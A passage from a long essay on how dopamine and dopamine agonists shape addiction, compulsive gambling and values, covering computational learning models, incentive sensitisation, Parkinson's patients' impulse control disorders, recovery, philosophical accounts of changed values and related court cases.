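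The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy had earlier described addicts as people who maximise their satisfaction over time with a good that becomes more valuable the more they use it. Redish's agents end up failing to maximise reward, because they turn down larger rewards for a smaller one. In his model, learning alone can produce this shift, without any change in the agent's sensitivity to dopamine. An agent that stopped taking the drug would keep the inflated value it had learned for the drug until something corrected it.

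### Tests with cocaine and nicotine

If cocaine always produces a prediction error, an animal that already expects cocaine after cue A should still learn about cue B when the two appear together, as animals did when researchers activated their dopamine cells with a pulse of light. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine. Cue A blocked learning about cue B, as it does with food.

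Another test went against the model. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) describes how Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. According to the model, each small dose should still have added value to the remaining lever. The rats' behaviour was instead closer to what we would expect if they had noticed that the doses were smaller.

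Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders* that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine stops dopamine cells from taking dopamine back up, and the accumulated dopamine slows the cells' firing by acting on their own receptors. Nicotine makes the cells fire in more bursts, which is closer to the signal in the model. They gave rats either food or nicotine infusions. The first cue already predicted the reward for only half of the rats when the second cue appeared. Later the rats could press a lever whose only effect was to switch on the second cue. A score of 0.5 means they pressed it no more than a lever that did nothing.

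| Reward | Score when the first cue already predicted it | Score when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The first cue blocked learning about the second with food but not with nicotine. But neither nicotine group scored reliably above 0.5, so there was hardly any learning to block, and the difference between food and nicotine was not significant ($p = 0.08$). Jaffe and colleagues then picked out the seven nicotine rats that had responded most to the first cue. These scored 0.74 on the second cue, compared with 0.50 for the least responsive rats. Strong and weak responders to food scored about the same (0.65 and 0.66).

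Redish takes this as support for a narrower version of his model, in which the runaway happens only in the minority of animals that become addicted. He thinks the others may be keeping the drug at a preferred level in the blood, which is why rats press more often when each dose is smaller. That would also explain the cocaine results. The idea is reasonable, but seven rats are weak evidence for it, and animals selected for a strong response to one nicotine cue might well respond strongly to another for reasons unrelated to a floor under the error.

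The model was more accurate about dopamine itself. It predicts that an experienced user has two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug, whereas with an expected natural reward dopamine surges only at the cue. Recordings in rats showed both surges. Later work found the cue's surge in the core of the nucleus accumbens and the drug's in the shell, so they may not be one error signal appearing twice.

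Evidence from people is harder to reconcile with the idea that a drug simply adds to the error. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles* describes brain scans of people who had used cocaine for 18 years on average, taken while they played games for small sums. The users chose riskier strategies than non-users, and their brains produced weaker error signals when an unexpected reward arrived or an expected one didn't. However, the reward was money rather than cocaine, and the model makes no claim about error signals without the drug. Belief about the drug also matters. In *Belief about nicotine selectively modulates value and reward prediction error signals*, smokers who thought their cigarette contained no nicotine had much weaker value and error signals in the striatum than smokers who thought it did. If $D$ were purely chemical, the smokers' beliefs should not have affected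 it.

The National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2019) reports that dopamine cells in rats with a history of taking cocaine no longer slowed their firing when an expected reward failed to appear. Their response to an unexpected reward was also smaller and badly timed. Both changes were recorded after at least a month without cocaine. This may matter more for gamblers than the effect of pramipexole, which masks the dip in firing only while it is bound to receptors. A rat without the dip would keep learning too little from losses even with no drug in its body, so its stored values might be accurate on the day it stopped taking cocaine and go wrong afterwards.

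### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that drugs change how strongly a reward attracts people, not how valuable they remember it being. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they again argue that dopamine produces "wanting" and has little to do with "liking". Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people oversensitive, so drug cues trigger more and more wanting, while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

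The evidence that wanting and liking are separate comes largely from the facial expressions rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. These expressions let researchers measure pleasure without making the animal work for a reward. Berridge and Robinson found that altering dopamine changed how hard rats would pursue a reward but didn't change their expressions. Altering the brain's opioid signals did change them. Older work with electrodes in human brains had already suggested that wanting and liking may be separate, since the places that patients stimulated most were not always those they found most pleasant.

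Redish's model can also describe wanting, as the learned value of the situation that an action leads to. Dopamine matters in this model because it builds that value. In Robinson and Berridge's account, dopamine also acts later, when the person meets the cue again. We could test between the two accounts by changing the state of an animal's brain after it learns about a cue and before it meets the cue again, with no chance to learn anything new in between. If the cue's pull changes immediately, that pull can't be a copy of what the animal stored.

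### The salt experiment and the gain model

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge trained rats to expect a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth whenever a particular lever slid out of the wall. The rats hated the salty water and kept away from that lever, but they approached and nibbled another lever that signaled sugar. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies behave as if badly short of sodium, a state the animals had never been in. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it much as they did the sugar lever. They had not tasted salt in the new state, so the lever's attraction couldn't have come from a new prediction error.

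A simple learner of the kind in Redish's model fails here because it has stored a negative value for the salt lever and needs several good experiences to raise it. A planner might do better by reasoning that the lever brings salt and that salt is now good, but these rats had no experience that could have taught them that salt had become good. Some part of the brain must combine what the lever predicts with what the body currently needs.

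Jun Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had already published a model of this kind in 2009, after an earlier salt experiment. The value that drives behaviour when a cue appears is

$$\tilde{V} = \kappa\, r + \gamma V'$$

where $r$ is the reward that the animal has learned to expect, $V'$ is the learned value of what comes next, and $\kappa$ is a gain set by the current state of the body and the dopamine system. With $\kappa = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary learned value. Hunger or a dopamine drug raises $\kappa$ and a full stomach lowers it. Suppose $r = 2$, $V' = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The cue is worth 2.9 at normal gain, 4.9 if the gain doubles and 1.9 if it halves. $r$ stays at 2 throughout, and the cue returns to 2.9 as soon as the gain returns to 1.

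Multiplication alone doesn't explain the salt lever, because a positive gain can't make a negative value positive. If salt is worth −3, doubling the gain makes it −6. The animal's state has to add something to the reward. If a sodium shortage adds 5, the lever's value rises from −3 to +2. Multiplication suits a drug that exaggerates attractions people already have, while addition suits a bodily need that creates a new one.

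In this framework, incentive sensitisation is a gain that gets stuck above 1, at least for cues linked with the drug. It doesn't fit neatly into either the temporary or the learned category of shifts. The extra wanting outlasts the drug, as a learned shift does, but the stored values are correct and more experience of the drug wouldn't fix it. A former smoker with a stuck gain could know exactly how little he enjoys cigarettes and still want one whenever he sees a packet.

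People probably differ in how much their wanting depends on dopamine. Some animals approach a cue that predicts food, while others go straight to where the food will appear. Schad, Smolka and colleagues (2020) looked for the same two types in 129 men, using eye-tracking and brain scans. The men drawn to cues showed a dopamine-style error signal in the brain, while the others seemed to learn by building a model of what leads to what. If that carries over to drugs, the same dose would make cues compelling for one person and only informative for another, which would help explain why most people who try a drug never become addicted.

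Critics such as Badiani and Nutt argue that people and animals use opioids without needing the dopamine system that incentive-sensitization theory depends on. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) maintain that their theory covers opioids, but concede that this is controversial. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* accepts that motivation increases in addiction but objects that the theory leaves out whatever normally restrains it, including how people handle frustration when they can't get the drug. This is a fair point for Parkinson's patients, since those with compulsive behaviour also have trouble holding back a response.

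### From choice to habit

A third account holds that addiction changes which system picks the action. A rat that presses a lever because it expects cheese is acting towards a goal. After enough practice, it may press out of habit when it sees the lever. Experimenters can tell the two apart by making the cheese disgusting, for instance by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and then giving the lever back. A rat acting towards a goal stops pressing, while a rat acting from habit continues even though it no longer wants the cheese.

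Animals stop if they have had little training but tend to continue after long training. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol appear to speed up this change. Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins built a theory of addiction on this. As *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* summarises it, drug use begins as a voluntary act, becomes a habit and ends as a compulsion, while control moves from the ventral to the dorsal striatum. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* points out that Robinson and Berridge agree with Everitt and Robbins about which brain system drugs first act on, but disagree about what that system does and which later change turns use into addiction.

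According to the habit account, a person may keep taking a drug they neither want nor like, because the expected outcome no longer guides the action. This does happen, as when a smoker lights a cigarette and then notices one already burning in the ashtray, but the account describes much of addiction badly. Redish gives the example of an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs. Habit cannot explain the robbery, which requires a plan, often a new one, with the drug as its goal. Craving is also directed at something, so a person who craves must be representing an outcome. And people can crave without relapsing and relapse without craving, which suggests that more than one process leads back to the drug.

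*Computational modelling reveals contrasting effects on reinforcement learning and cognitive flexibility* (Kanen, Ersche and colleagues, 2019) gives direct evidence that stimulant users repeat choices regardless of results. The study reanalysed data from a game in which the better of two pictures kept changing, played by 18 people dependent on cocaine or amphetamine, 19 healthy people and 19 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The model that best fit their choices had separate learning rates for reward and for its absence, plus two "stickiness" parameters, one for choosing the same picture again and one for choosing the same side of the screen, whatever the result had been. On placebo, the stimulant users stuck to a picture more than healthy people did. They also learned less from rewards and more from their absence.

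That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that addiction consists of ignoring bad outcomes. The drug results were stranger, because two drugs with opposite actions had similar effects. All the participants took a single dose of pramipexole in one session and a single dose of amisulpride, which blocks the receptors that pramipexole activates, in another. Both drugs increased learning from failure in healthy people, although the hidden-dip account predicts that pramipexole should reduce it. In stimulant users, both drugs improved learning from reward and reduced some of the repetition. Perhaps the single dose of pramipexole lowered dopamine release, as it may have done in the gambling experiment with healthy young men, and so partly imitated a blocker. If so, single doses are a poor guide to the effects of months of treatment.

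### Choosing something else

Many heavily addicted animals and people easily choose something other than the drug, although all of these accounts imply that they should find this hard. When Serge Ahmed's laboratory in France let rats choose between a lever that gave cocaine and one that gave water sweetened with saccharin, the rats reliably chose the saccharin. Yet when the number of lever presses required for each further reward keeps doubling, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin.

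Redish suggests that the two tests use different systems, one that has learned that pressing is good and one that compares outcomes, and that these systems value cocaine differently. In a later experiment, a minority of rats chose cocaine even when another lever was available. The same rats would cross an electrified floor to reach it. Addiction may therefore be the exception among animals that take drugs, as it roughly is among people.

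Social contact competes with drugs at least as well as sugar does. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between a dose of methamphetamine and opening a door to another rat. The rats nearly always opened the door, even those that had met the usual criteria for addiction. They went back to the drug mainly when the experimenters delayed the meeting or punished it with a shock. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* describes mice that had learned to prefer a compartment where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different compartment reversed the preference and protected the mice against regaining it, but four more cocaine sessions of the same length overcame that protection. This looks like two learned values competing on roughly equal terms, rather than a drug value that grows without limit.

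People respond to alternatives too, choosing cocaine less often as the money offered instead increases. Carl Hart, who ran such experiments at Columbia University, reports that crack and methamphetamine users nearly always took 20 dollars over a dose. Clinics use this effect when they pay patients in vouchers for clean urine tests. Hart's result is weaker than it sounds, because users could buy the drug with the cash later. But they still put off an available dose, which a helpless compulsion wouldn't allow.

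Many addicted people also recover. The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in his 2009 book that addiction is a disorder of choice. He pointed to large American surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug no longer were, usually without treatment and often by about the age of 30. Lee Robins found that only about one in eight soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam became addicted again within three years of coming home.

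Surveys of this kind tend to miss people who have died or are in prison, and they count mild cases along with severe ones. A bigger problem for Heyman's argument is that stopping a drug doesn't show that the change in motivation has reversed. The soldiers had left behind the places, smells and friends they associated with heroin, so an inflated value or a stuck gain might have persisted without affecting their behavior. For someone with a job and small children, the alternatives can also grow until they outweigh the drug. Redish's model allows for that, since the drug's value rises with experience but people still choose a large enough alternative. He expected vouchers to work best in people who had not been using for long.

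People can fail to stop, however, without having mislearned anything. They discount delayed rewards along a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, roughly $r/(1 + kd)$, where $r$ is the size of the reward, $d$ is the delay and $k$ sets the steepness. Suppose $k$ is 1 per day, a cigarette is worth 10, and not smoking it brings a benefit worth 30 three days later. Ten days ahead, the cigarette is worth $10/11$, or 0.9, and the benefit $30/14$, or 2.1, so the smoker sincerely intends to refuse. Once the cigarette is in his hand, it is worth 10 and the benefit 7.5, so he smokes. His values stayed the same, in the sense that the curve never changed. Addicted people tend to have steep curves, and patients with steeper ones relapse more. Prompting them to imagine particular future events in detail flattens the curve and has reduced drug use in some trials.

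In *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, Holton and Berridge (2014) look for a position between the two extremes in the title. They compare the dopamine system to vision, which people also can't directly control. Someone looking at a visual illusion can't decide to stop seeing two equal lines as unequal, but can still decide not to cut wood by eye. Similarly, an addicted person may be unable to stop feeling a cue's pull but still have some say in whether to follow it. This fits the experiments better than either extreme. It also allows for degrees of control, since someone who can resist the pull on most evenings will still give in on some, and giving in once may be enough for a relapse.

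### Gambling on an agonist

*Disordered gambling* points out that Redish's model makes addiction depend on a dopamine signal that only a drug can supply, yet people become addicted to gambling without one. Later models try to explain how addiction can develop without a drug. In *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, the agent relies on a simplified map of which situations follow which, formed during a long period of taking the reward without resisting. The map doesn't change when the agent later tries to resist temptation, so the reward keeps coming as a surprise and the dopamine signal doesn't fade.

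Redish and colleagues offered another explanation in 2007. Their simulated gambler learned normally from wins, but after a loss it tended to classify the situation as a different one. Losses therefore lowered the value of another category and left the value of the one associated with winning unchanged. Like real gamblers, the simulated gambler was especially vulnerable to near misses and to a surprising early win. In this model, the background level of dopamine controls how stable the categories are, so an agonist could plausibly interfere with how a gambler interprets losses without masking the dopamine dips that follow them.

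Compulsive gambling on a dopamine agonist has much in common with drug addiction. Both involve the ventral striatum, where cues can release too much dopamine, and in both, people can pursue things they don't enjoy. The important difference is that the agonist isn't tied to anything the patient does. A cocaine user's dopamine surges because he took cocaine, so the learning attaches to cocaine and its surroundings. A gambler takes his tablet hours before he plays, so the drug alone doesn't attach learning to the slot machine any more than to the bus ride there.

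A steady extra signal would have little effect in a simple learner. If the drug adds a constant $c$ to every prediction error, the value of each option the patient keeps trying settles at its true worth plus $c$, so the differences between them stay the same. Only things he gave up before taking the drug would become relatively less attractive, because their values never received the extra $c$. With Redish's floor, every activity would grow in value without limit, and the one he did most often would grow fastest. That would fit Scanferla and Djamshidian's observation that most of these disorders may grow out of existing hobbies or quirks, but the floor is the least supported part of the model, even for cocaine.

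The gain model explains the effects of a drug without a target much better, because multiplying adds most to whatever already attracted the patient most. Doubling the gain adds 5 to a cue worth 5 but only 1 to a cue worth 1. Suppose an evening at the casino attracts him with a strength of 2, and the harm to his savings and marriage weighs 3 against it. He stays at home. If the drug doubles the attraction to 4 and leaves the harm at 3, he goes. He needn't have learned anything false, and when the gain drops he stays at home again, which fits patients whose gambling stops soon after they come off an agonist. Whether he returns to gambling later depends on what he learned during the months he gambled.

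The habit account fits these patients least well. When habits take over, control is supposed to shift to the dorsal striatum, but the drug overstimulates the ventral striatum. A man who drives to a new casino after his wife has had him banned from the old one also isn't acting from habit. Punding may be an exception, since patients who continue it without finding it rewarding are much more like the rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled cheese.

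Some patients do become addicted to the treatment itself. In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, which Scanferla and Djamshidian report in 2% to 10% of patients depending on the study, people take far more medication than their movement requires, hoard it, and go through withdrawal when a doctor cuts the dose. A fast-acting tablet produces a rise in dopamine that the patient can feel, so the patient can learn to link the reward to taking the tablet. This is ordinary drug addiction by any of the three accounts. The same review mentions Parkinson's patients who began using crack cocaine compulsively after starting an agonist. The two processes may well have combined in these patients, with the agonist making a new reward more attractive and the cocaine supplying its own surge of dopamine with each use.

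## Whether the old values return, and how patients see the change

Pramipexole and ropinirole leave the body within a few days of the last tablet. If these dopamine agonists only changed how strongly patients' learned values influenced their choices, patients should lose the urge to gamble almost as quickly. Some do, but others need months, and a few are still gambling years later. We don't know how much of the recovery comes from stopping the drug, because nobody has randomly assigned patients to stop or continue. The German guideline *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* found only observational studies.

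### After the drug stops

In the French cohort, researchers followed 30 patients with an impulse control disorder (ICD) who had stopped taking their agonist. The American Academy of Neurology reports that half of them no longer had the disorder after a year. The interviews took place once a year, so they can't show whether recovery took a week or eleven months.

The half who did not recover are more informative, since a year is about a hundred times longer than the drug needs to clear. A few might have had an impulse control disorder whatever they took, but only about 7% of the patients not taking agonists in Luxembourg had one. That rate would account for two of the 30 patients, and 15 did not recover. Levodopa may account for a few more, because most people who stop taking an agonist still need it. With only 30 patients, the true share who recover within a year could be anywhere from about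 a third to two thirds.

Some of the patients who recovered after stopping their drugs would probably have recovered anyway. In the Italian ICARUS study, roughly a third of cases cleared up each year, although the study was not designed to take patients off their drugs. The comparison is rough because many of those cases were mild, and mild cases probably come and go more easily.

A Japanese study shows the same thing more clearly. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, looked back at 141 patients at one hospital in Aomori. Thirty had a compulsive behaviour at the start. Two years later, 18 of them had recovered, while 14 of the other 111 patients had developed one. The median change in agonist dose was zero in both those who recovered and those who didn't. At most two of the 18 had cut an agonist, and half were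 still taking one. The most common behaviour at the start was an excessive hobby, which may fade more easily than gambling.

The patients who did not recover were younger than those who did (a median of 66, against 77), and half of them took pergolide, an older agonist, compared with one of the 18 who recovered. The two differences may be linked. Kon and colleagues explain that Japanese doctors must tell patients on the newer agonists not to drive, so patients in rural areas who need a car may get pergolide instead, and these patients tend to be younger. Thirty patients are too few to separate the effects of age and the drug.

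Earlier studies that Kon and colleagues review found recovery in 58% of patients after a year in Spain, 73% after about two and a half years in the United States, 73% after three and a half years in Turkey, and 40% over the same period in Italy. In the first three, recovery was associated with a lower agonist dose or a dose reduction. The studies that covered fewer behaviours tended to find higher recovery rates, perhaps because a patient who switched from gambling to a behaviour the study didn't cover, such as sorting screws all night, was counted as recovered.

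The most pessimistic result comes from *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, which followed 78 patients with an impulse control disorder (ICD) and 71 without for an average of 4.4 years. At the end, 53.8% of the first group still had an ICD, and the paper suggests treating it as a chronic disorder. But doctors decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19% of that group and to cut the dose by more than half in another 13%, so the figure mostly describes patients who stayed on the drug. Doctors had reason to be reluctant, because movement slowed after treatment changes in 22% of the patients with an ICD, compared with 8.5% of those without.

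### Switching to levodopa

In a trial called REIN-PD, doctors tried to take patients off the agonist without losing the benefit for movement. *Behavioural and trait changes in parkinsonian patients with impulse control disorder* reports that they replaced the agonist with an equivalent dose of slow-release levodopa in 50 patients with an ICD and examined them 12 weeks later. The patients' scores on an interview about compulsive behaviour fell by 5.3 points on average, and they managed daily activities better. The standard deviation of the change in scores was 5.75 points, so if the changes followed a bell curve, nearly one patient in five did not improve on the interview.

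Everyone in the trial knew about the switch, and no group of patients with an ICD stayed on an agonist for comparison. Some of the improvement could therefore come from spontaneous recovery or a wish to please the doctor. But these disorders usually take much longer than 12 weeks to clear up by themselves, so the switch probably caused much of the improvement.

Before the switch, these patients were more anxious, angrier and more obsessive-compulsive than both medicated and untreated patients without an ICD, though no more impulsive on questionnaires. Those traits did not change over the 12 weeks. They may have preceded the drug and made the patients vulnerable to it, or they may take longer to fade. A later analysis, *Predictors of refractory impulse control disorder to dopamine agonists substitution therapy* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2019), suggests that more obsessive-compulsive patients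 respond worse to the switch, which fits the first possibility.

Perhaps half of the shifts end within a year of the last dose, and fewer end within the few days that a purely temporary shift should take. Slow or absent recovery looks more like a learned shift, but an oversensitive dopamine system would also take months to settle down. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare patients who return to the casino, where losses can correct an inflated value, with patients who have had themselves banned from it. They could not ethically ask patients to return, so they would have to study those who chose to.

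### Withdrawal

Stopping an agonist can also make patients ill. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, another part of the German guideline, defines dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome as a cluster of symptoms that follows reducing or stopping treatment and resembles stimulant withdrawal. Patients have anxiety, panic attacks, low mood, agitation and poor sleep. The team that named the syndrome in 2010 found that other Parkinson's drugs did not relieve it, according to NewYork-Presbyterian's *Reducing Dosage of Parkinson's Drugs Can Cause Symptoms*. Levodopa would help if patients simply lacked dopamine, so it seems more likely that they have come to depend on stimulation of the particular receptors that agonists favour.

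Estimates of how often dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome occurs range from about 5% to 25% of patients. Studies of past records put it at 14% to 18%. *A Pilot Prospective, Multicenter Observational Study of Dopamine Agonist Withdrawal Syndrome*, by Ray Chaudhuri, Todorova and colleagues, was the first study to follow patients forward from withdrawal. Twelve of the 51 patients (24%) developed the syndrome, and four of the 12 had severe symptoms, according to The Hospitalist's *Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome frequency determined prospectively*. REIN-PD reported only 5.3%, which can't be a share of all 50 of its patients, so the figure probably leaves some out. Those patients received levodopa as a replacement from the start, which may have softened the symptoms even if levodopa can't cure them.

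*Dopamine agonist withdrawal syndrome in Sardinian patients*, by Paolo, Pau and colleagues, reports the syndrome in 10 of 111 patients (9%). Those 10 had been taking more than two and a half times the agonist dose of the others. Six of them had never had an ICD, so patients can become dependent on the drug even if it hasn't changed what they pursue in a way a doctor would notice. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* lists the syndrome and ICDs among the long-term harms that greatly limit the use of these drugs.

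Withdrawal makes it harder to learn what a patient values. Someone who goes back to his tablets after three weeks of panic attacks may want to gamble again, or he may only want the panic to end. A patient who stops gambling because he is too depressed to leave the house hasn't recovered his old values.

### What patients know and what they tell

Few patients bring up their compulsive behaviour unless a doctor asks, and many see no problem in it. Doctors therefore often ask the husband or wife. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps by giving the same questionnaire separately to 42 Scandinavian patients on pramipexole or ropinirole and to the people closest to them.

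Patients' and partners' scores differed by only 0.3 points on average. Within a pair, however, the patient's score could be about 19 points above or below the partner's, even though the typical patient scored five. Patients rated their own compulsive sexual behaviour higher than their partners did, with top scores of 13 and six respectively. Three patients scored above the cut-off for a sexual disorder, but none of their partners' ratings put them above it. Only one partner reported a disorder that the patient did not.

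An earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs found the opposite, with partners reporting more sexual problems, more punding and more overuse of medication than the patients did. The Swiss patients had been ill for longer (11.8 years on average, against 7.6), and awareness of these side effects has grown since. The Scandinavian study may also overstate how well patients recognise these changes, because it excluded anyone with signs of cognitive impairment, and 58 of the 100 people in the wider study had no complete form from a relative.

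When a partner reports more than the patient, the patient may not see the behaviour, or may deny it. A patient who reports more knows about behaviour that his partner doesn't. The three Scandinavian patients must have noticed the change, and Staubo and colleagues suspect that people with the worst problems hide them out of shame or fear of losing the drug. Shame suggests that the patient judges the behaviour by standards he had before, but a man who fears losing the drug may be content with the behaviour, or may only want to stay able to walk.

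### Reckless generosity

Gambling and overeating look like failures even to people who know nothing about the patient, but giving money away does not. In *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues (2021) describe three men whom their clinic in Bern saw within 18 months.

The first patient, aged 49, was taking 16 mg of ropinirole a day. He had begun to support three asylum seekers, took one into his house and gave them more than 15,000 Swiss francs, partly borrowed from his parents. He felt deep compassion for the men and did not want to stop, though he could not afford it. The second, a 47-year-old taxi driver on pramipexole, drove customers for free and lent some of them thousands of francs. He told the clinic he did not want to lend the money but felt sorry for people and could not refuse. The third, a businessman of 56, gave his massage therapist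 an estimated 2.9 million francs over four years. She had told him she would be ruined without it. Later she sent several demands a day, and he kept paying partly in the hope of getting his money back. He hid the payments from his wife and could not explain them to himself.

Two of the men met the criteria for hypomania, a milder form of mania with raised mood and energy, and the third had been in high spirits until he stopped ropinirole. All three had a stronger sex drive, but each said sex was not the reason for his giving. The taxi driver had gone from shy to jovial and had lost 27,000 francs on the stock market. The generosity was part of a wider change, and a doctor who asked only about gambling would have missed the giving. Amstutz and colleagues think such generosity goes unreported because people see it as a good quality and don't connect it with a drug.

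The first man agreed to halve his ropinirole and take a little more levodopa, and two months later he was giving less. This is an exception to what Corvol and colleagues found in France, where patients who cut the dose by half still had a high rate of ICDs. The taxi driver's generosity faded gradually after levodopa replaced his pramipexole. The businessman went on giving for five months after he stopped ropinirole, but by then he was trying to recover earlier payments, a motive that did not depend on the drug. He became apathetic after stopping, and once lent an acquaintance 1,000 francs under pressure.

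Experiments suggest one way a drug could make people generous to strangers. Amstutz and colleagues describe a study in which healthy women divided money between themselves and other people. After a single dose of pramipexole, they gave less to those closest to them and more to people they hardly knew. Most people give less the more socially distant the recipient is, and the drug weakened this tendency. Another study found that Parkinson's patients with an ICD minded less than others when someone failed to repay their trust, which could lead them to keep lending. But the results are mixed, as amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, made women less generous to people close to them and men more generous.

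### Changed values or a failure to act on them

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on second-order desires is mainly about which first-order desire, such as the wish to gamble, a person wants to act on. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and takes the drug against his will, while the other is glad of it and would renew it if it faded. Frankfurt also described the "wanton", who acts on his strongest desire and does not care which one it is.

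The men in Bern fit this scheme well. The taxi driver resembles the unwilling addict, since he lent money while wanting to refuse. On Frankfurt's view, the drug overpowered his will. The man with the asylum seekers is closer to the willing addict. He acted as he wanted to act, and one could fairly say that his values had changed.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. If a man wants to gamble and also wants to be rid of that want, he has two conflicting desires, and being second-order doesn't make one of them more his own. Watson looked instead to what a person judges worth doing, which may differ from anything he feels drawn to. On this view, we should ask patients what they think is worth doing as well as what they want. The first man in Bern could say that he wanted to keep helping, but it would matter more whether he thought three strangers had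 a better claim on his parents' savings than his parents did. He might have, since people who take in refugees often make sacrifices that their families find absurd.

A dopamine agonist might produce both a desire and the patient's endorsement of it. For Frankfurt, a person who identifies with a desire owns it, however he came to have it. Other philosophers reply that a value isn't a person's own if it bypassed his judgement. That seems right about ropinirole, but the same rule would also apply to a Parkinson's patient's caution before treatment, which may come from his lack of dopamine, and to the energy he regains on levodopa, which nobody tells him isn't his own.

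A patient's judgements during and after treatment can give some evidence on whether his values changed.

| | The drug changed his values | The drug weakened his control | He acts without reflecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| During treatment | Defends the behaviour and plans for it | Condemns it and tries to prevent it | Has no view until someone asks |
| On hearing that the drug may be the cause | Sees little reason to change | Wants to stop the drug or cut the dose | Could go either way |
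| After recovery | Condemns it, and finds his earlier reasons strange | Condemns it, as he did all along | Judges it for the first time |

A patient could condemn his behaviour after recovering under any of the three columns, so regret after treatment does little to distinguish them. What a patient says while still on the drug is much better evidence, but most testimony about these drugs comes from people who have already stopped. The cases of the man who fought with himself outside the massage parlour and the patient horrified by his urge to kill cats point to weakened control. The case of the man who helped asylum seekers points mostly to changed values, though he agreed to a lower dose, which a man wholly at ease with his generosity might have refused.

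The questionnaires that Staubo and colleagues used record how often a patient has each problem. Doctors could get better evidence by adding one question, whether the patient would keep the urge if he could choose, and asking it first on the full dose and again some months after a reduction. A patient whose answer changes from yes to no has probably had a change of values, and one who answers no both times has probably had trouble controlling the urge. Some patients will give confused answers, and hypomania makes any confident answer given on the drug harder to trust.

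### In court

Judges have had to handle these cases without such evidence. Most of the well-known lawsuits are against manufacturers. Gary Charbonneau gambled away more than 260,000 dollars while taking pramipexole, and in 2008 a federal jury in Minnesota awarded him 8.2 million dollars from the companies that sold it, nearly all of it punitive damages. In France, Didier Jambart took ropinirole from 2003, became addicted to gambling and sex, and stole to pay for his bets. He recovered after stopping the drug in 2005, a year before the warning appeared. In 2012 an appeal court in Rennes ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay him about 197,000 euros.

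These courts only had to find that the drug was a cause and that the company should have warned the man. They did not need to decide whether the drug had changed his values or overcome his self-control, because the failure to warn harmed him in either case.

Criminal courts ask about the patient's state of mind. Scanferla and Djamshidian mention a man who was taking ropinirole when police arrested him for maiming and killing dozens of cats, and who stopped once he was off the drug. Unlike the patient who was horrified by the same urge, he acted on it. Families face a similar question, and the same review notes that carers grow resentful when they believe the patient is behaving wilfully.

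In the English case *R v Kingston*, a man who had sexually assaulted a boy claimed that a blackmailer had secretly drugged him and that he would otherwise have controlled his desire. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction, but the House of Lords restored it in 1994 because he had still intended the act. The drug was not an agonist, but the same reasoning would apply to patients taking one. A patient who steals from his employer to pay for slot machines plans the theft and so intends it. He would be guilty whether the drug had changed his values or weakened his control, and its effect could only reduce his sentence.

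A printed warning helps the manufacturer but may hurt the patient, since a prosecutor can ask why he kept taking the tablets after reading the leaflet. That question is fair if he noticed the change and hid it, but much less fair if he thought he had simply become more generous.

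## Stimulants, levodopa and serotonin drugs in healthy people

Patients who gamble while on a dopamine agonist have usually taken it for months, and most have a disease that had already changed their dopamine system. The effects of a single dose in healthy volunteers are easier to interpret, because each volunteer can also be tested on a placebo and most of the drug is gone by the next day. The volunteers' choices change far less than the patients' do, but some of the changes affect what we would ordinarily call values, such as how much they care about a stranger's pain.

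### Willingness to work

The best-established effect of changing dopamine levels is on physical effort. According to *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults*, many experiments in people and animals have found that blocking or destroying striatal dopamine shifts choices towards easy, poorly rewarded options, and that raising it does the reverse. Parkinson's patients off their medication gave up money to avoid squeezing a handgrip, but on medication they chose the hard, well-paid squeezes as often as healthy people did.

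How these drugs affect willingness to make a mental effort is less settled. Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine Promotes Cognitive Effort by Biasing the Benefits Versus Costs*, tested this in 50 healthy adults using a memory task with easier and harder levels. Participants did the task, took 20 mg of methylphenidate, 400 mg of sulpiride or a placebo, and then chose between a harder level for more money and an easier one for less. Because they did the task before taking the drug, the drug couldn't have changed their choices by improving their performance. In a separate session, a PET scan measured how fast each person's striatum makes dopamine (their synthesis capacity).

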